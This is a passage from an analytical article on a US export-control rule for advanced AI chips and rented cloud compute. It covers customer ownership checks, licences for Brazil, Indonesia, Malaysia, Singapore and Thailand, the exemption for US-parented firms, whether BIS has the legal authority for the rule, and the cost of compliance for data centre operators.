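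BIS also has not explained whether all 800 chips count if the Australian company uses 300 for its client and 500 for its own research. Nor has it said how the rule applies if the company trains a model for general sale and one of its hundred buyers is Chinese. Read literally, the rule would treat the company as "providing" a model to a restricted customer, though it would be a stretch to say that all its computing was for that one buyer. The company could usually send the finished weights to the same client without a licence, because the rule also repealed the control on model weights.

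Suppose a British company belongs to a holding company in the British Virgin Islands and declines to name the people who ultimately own it. The operator cannot complete its checks and tells the reseller, which then has presumptive knowledge. The reseller can probably resolve this if the operator refuses the customer or limits it to far fewer chips. Otherwise the reseller needs a licence or better evidence of who the owners are.

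If the British company instead supplies an ownership chart with a nominee's name at the top, the presumption may never arise, because the operator has provided an answer. The rule therefore handles missing information better than false information, and an operator that honestly reports a gap can face more trouble than one that carelessly passes on a false chart. Both still have to notice other warning signs. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, 800 H100s cost about $14 million a year, so a new company with no revenue should be able to explain who is paying.

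### Licences for five countries

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, or to transfer them within one of those countries, whatever the buyer intends to do with them. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries unacceptable, and the Commerce Secretary can add more countries to the list. The reseller in the illustrative order would now need a licence if its customer were in one of the four listed Southeast Asian countries, even if that customer had no connection with China.

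According to National Law Review, BIS will consider how effective the country's export controls are and how well its government cooperates on enforcement. An honest Malaysian company could wait longer, or lose its order, because of its government's failings. But BIS can ask questions before the chips leave, which it had no formal opportunity to do for most of Megaspeed's purchases.

The licence requirement does not apply if the ultimate consignee or end user is headquartered in the United States or has an American ultimate parent, so an American cloud company can equip its data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. The supplier must report each exempt transaction to BIS by the first business day of the following month. The report lists the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional end users, the product, its TPP,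 the quantity and the date.

These reports will give BIS a regular record of chips going to American companies abroad, though private suppliers will not be able to search it. The exemption also gives companies a reason to appear American. The rule accepts a US headquarters for either the company or its parent, so on a literal reading a company headquartered in Delaware might qualify even if its parent were Chinese. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that the exemption does not displace other export controls, so the older licence requirement would still apply because of the Chinese parent, but the supplier would have to identify that parent to know a licence was needed.

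American ownership does not exempt a data centre from section 744.24 either. The American company in Malaysia can import its chips without a licence, but needs one to rent more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese companies.

### Did BIS have the power to do this?

The main legal objection is that Congress gave the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) authority over items and their movements, whereas renting out computing power is a service. BIS issues its rules under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) describes the Act as authorising the bureau to regulate exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, including by restricting the end uses for which items may be supplied.

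Congress had been considering extending that authority to cloud access through the Remote Access Security Act. WilmerHale reports that BIS had advocated for the bill, apparently because it thought the law needed to change. Critics can reasonably ask why BIS sought a power it now claims it already had. The bill has had some support from both parties, but it will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

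BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". This is a good argument for new shipments, because a licence for a server going to a particular data centre is an ordinary export licence, and BIS has long restricted exports based on how the buyer will use them. The supplier can comply without anyone deciding whether computing power counts as an export.

BIS's case is weaker for chips that are already installed. BIS can point out that the EAR's definition of a transfer includes a change of end use or end user within a country. But when an operator keeps the same machines and accepts a new tenant, the licence is very close to a licence to provide a service. BIS's case is weakest where it requires operators to get a licence to continue a service they were already providing, since neither the item nor its use has changed. Supporting a bill that removes doubt doesn't prove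 that BIS lacked the power, but together with the 2009 opinion, it makes it hard to accept that the older control always covered rentals.

A court may take a long time to decide any of this. Few companies that depend on BIS for licences want to sue it, and the 2018 Act exempts BIS's export rules from the usual statutes on public consultation and judicial review. Until there is a ruling or a new law, a foreign operator has to weigh the chance that BIS is wrong against the risk of losing access to American chips.

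### Confidentiality and cost

Data centre customers often expect their provider to keep their identity and plans secret. A drug company renting 2,000 chips may not want a server maker to know that it is training a model or who its partners are. The file on a European customer may also contain personal data protected by law, such as a shareholder's name and nationality. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that existing contracts may not entitle operators to the information they now need, or protect them if they have to interrupt a service.

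BIS requires information about the operator's checks, not necessarily every customer's identity documents. An operator might keep the full file for BIS and give its supplier a summary of its ownership findings and how much computing power each customer uses, without naming the customers. An independent auditor could confirm that the summary matched the file. This would protect customers better, but a supplier would be taking a risk if it relied on the summary before BIS confirmed that such a summary was "sufficient".

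Some of the compliance work falls on operators in countries that the United States considers allies. A data centre in Germany with no Chinese customers still has to document that it has none for every American server it buys. It also has to track computing power across linked sites and ask its resellers about their customers. Katten says projects in Europe can still buy and run American hardware for ordinary customers. The rule dropped the AI Diffusion Rule's limits on how many chips each country could receive, which had troubled allied governments more than the paperwork.

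The threshold could reduce the work if BIS let operators concentrate on large customers. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 H100s and 500 customers, of whom the largest 40 rent 9,300 chips. If the operator establishes that none of the 40 is covered, the other 460 can have at most 700 chips, or about 11.1 million TPP, so the data centre is below the limit whoever owns them. However, BIS expects checks on whether "any" customer has restricted owners. Read literally, this requires the operator to check all 460 small customers too, which would add a lot of work without changing the result.

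The rule is already in force, but BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster urges companies to comment on the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites. BIS has warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter licensing, so foreign governments also have a reason to find out where the chips are.

Malaysia's trade minister announced in November, before the rule came out, that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports. If Malaysia published these figures or shared them with BIS, a supplier could compare them with an operator's account of its business. A company that imported 5,000 chips but claimed to run 1,000 would clearly warrant more questions. Even accurate figures, though, would not show which customers log in from abroad.
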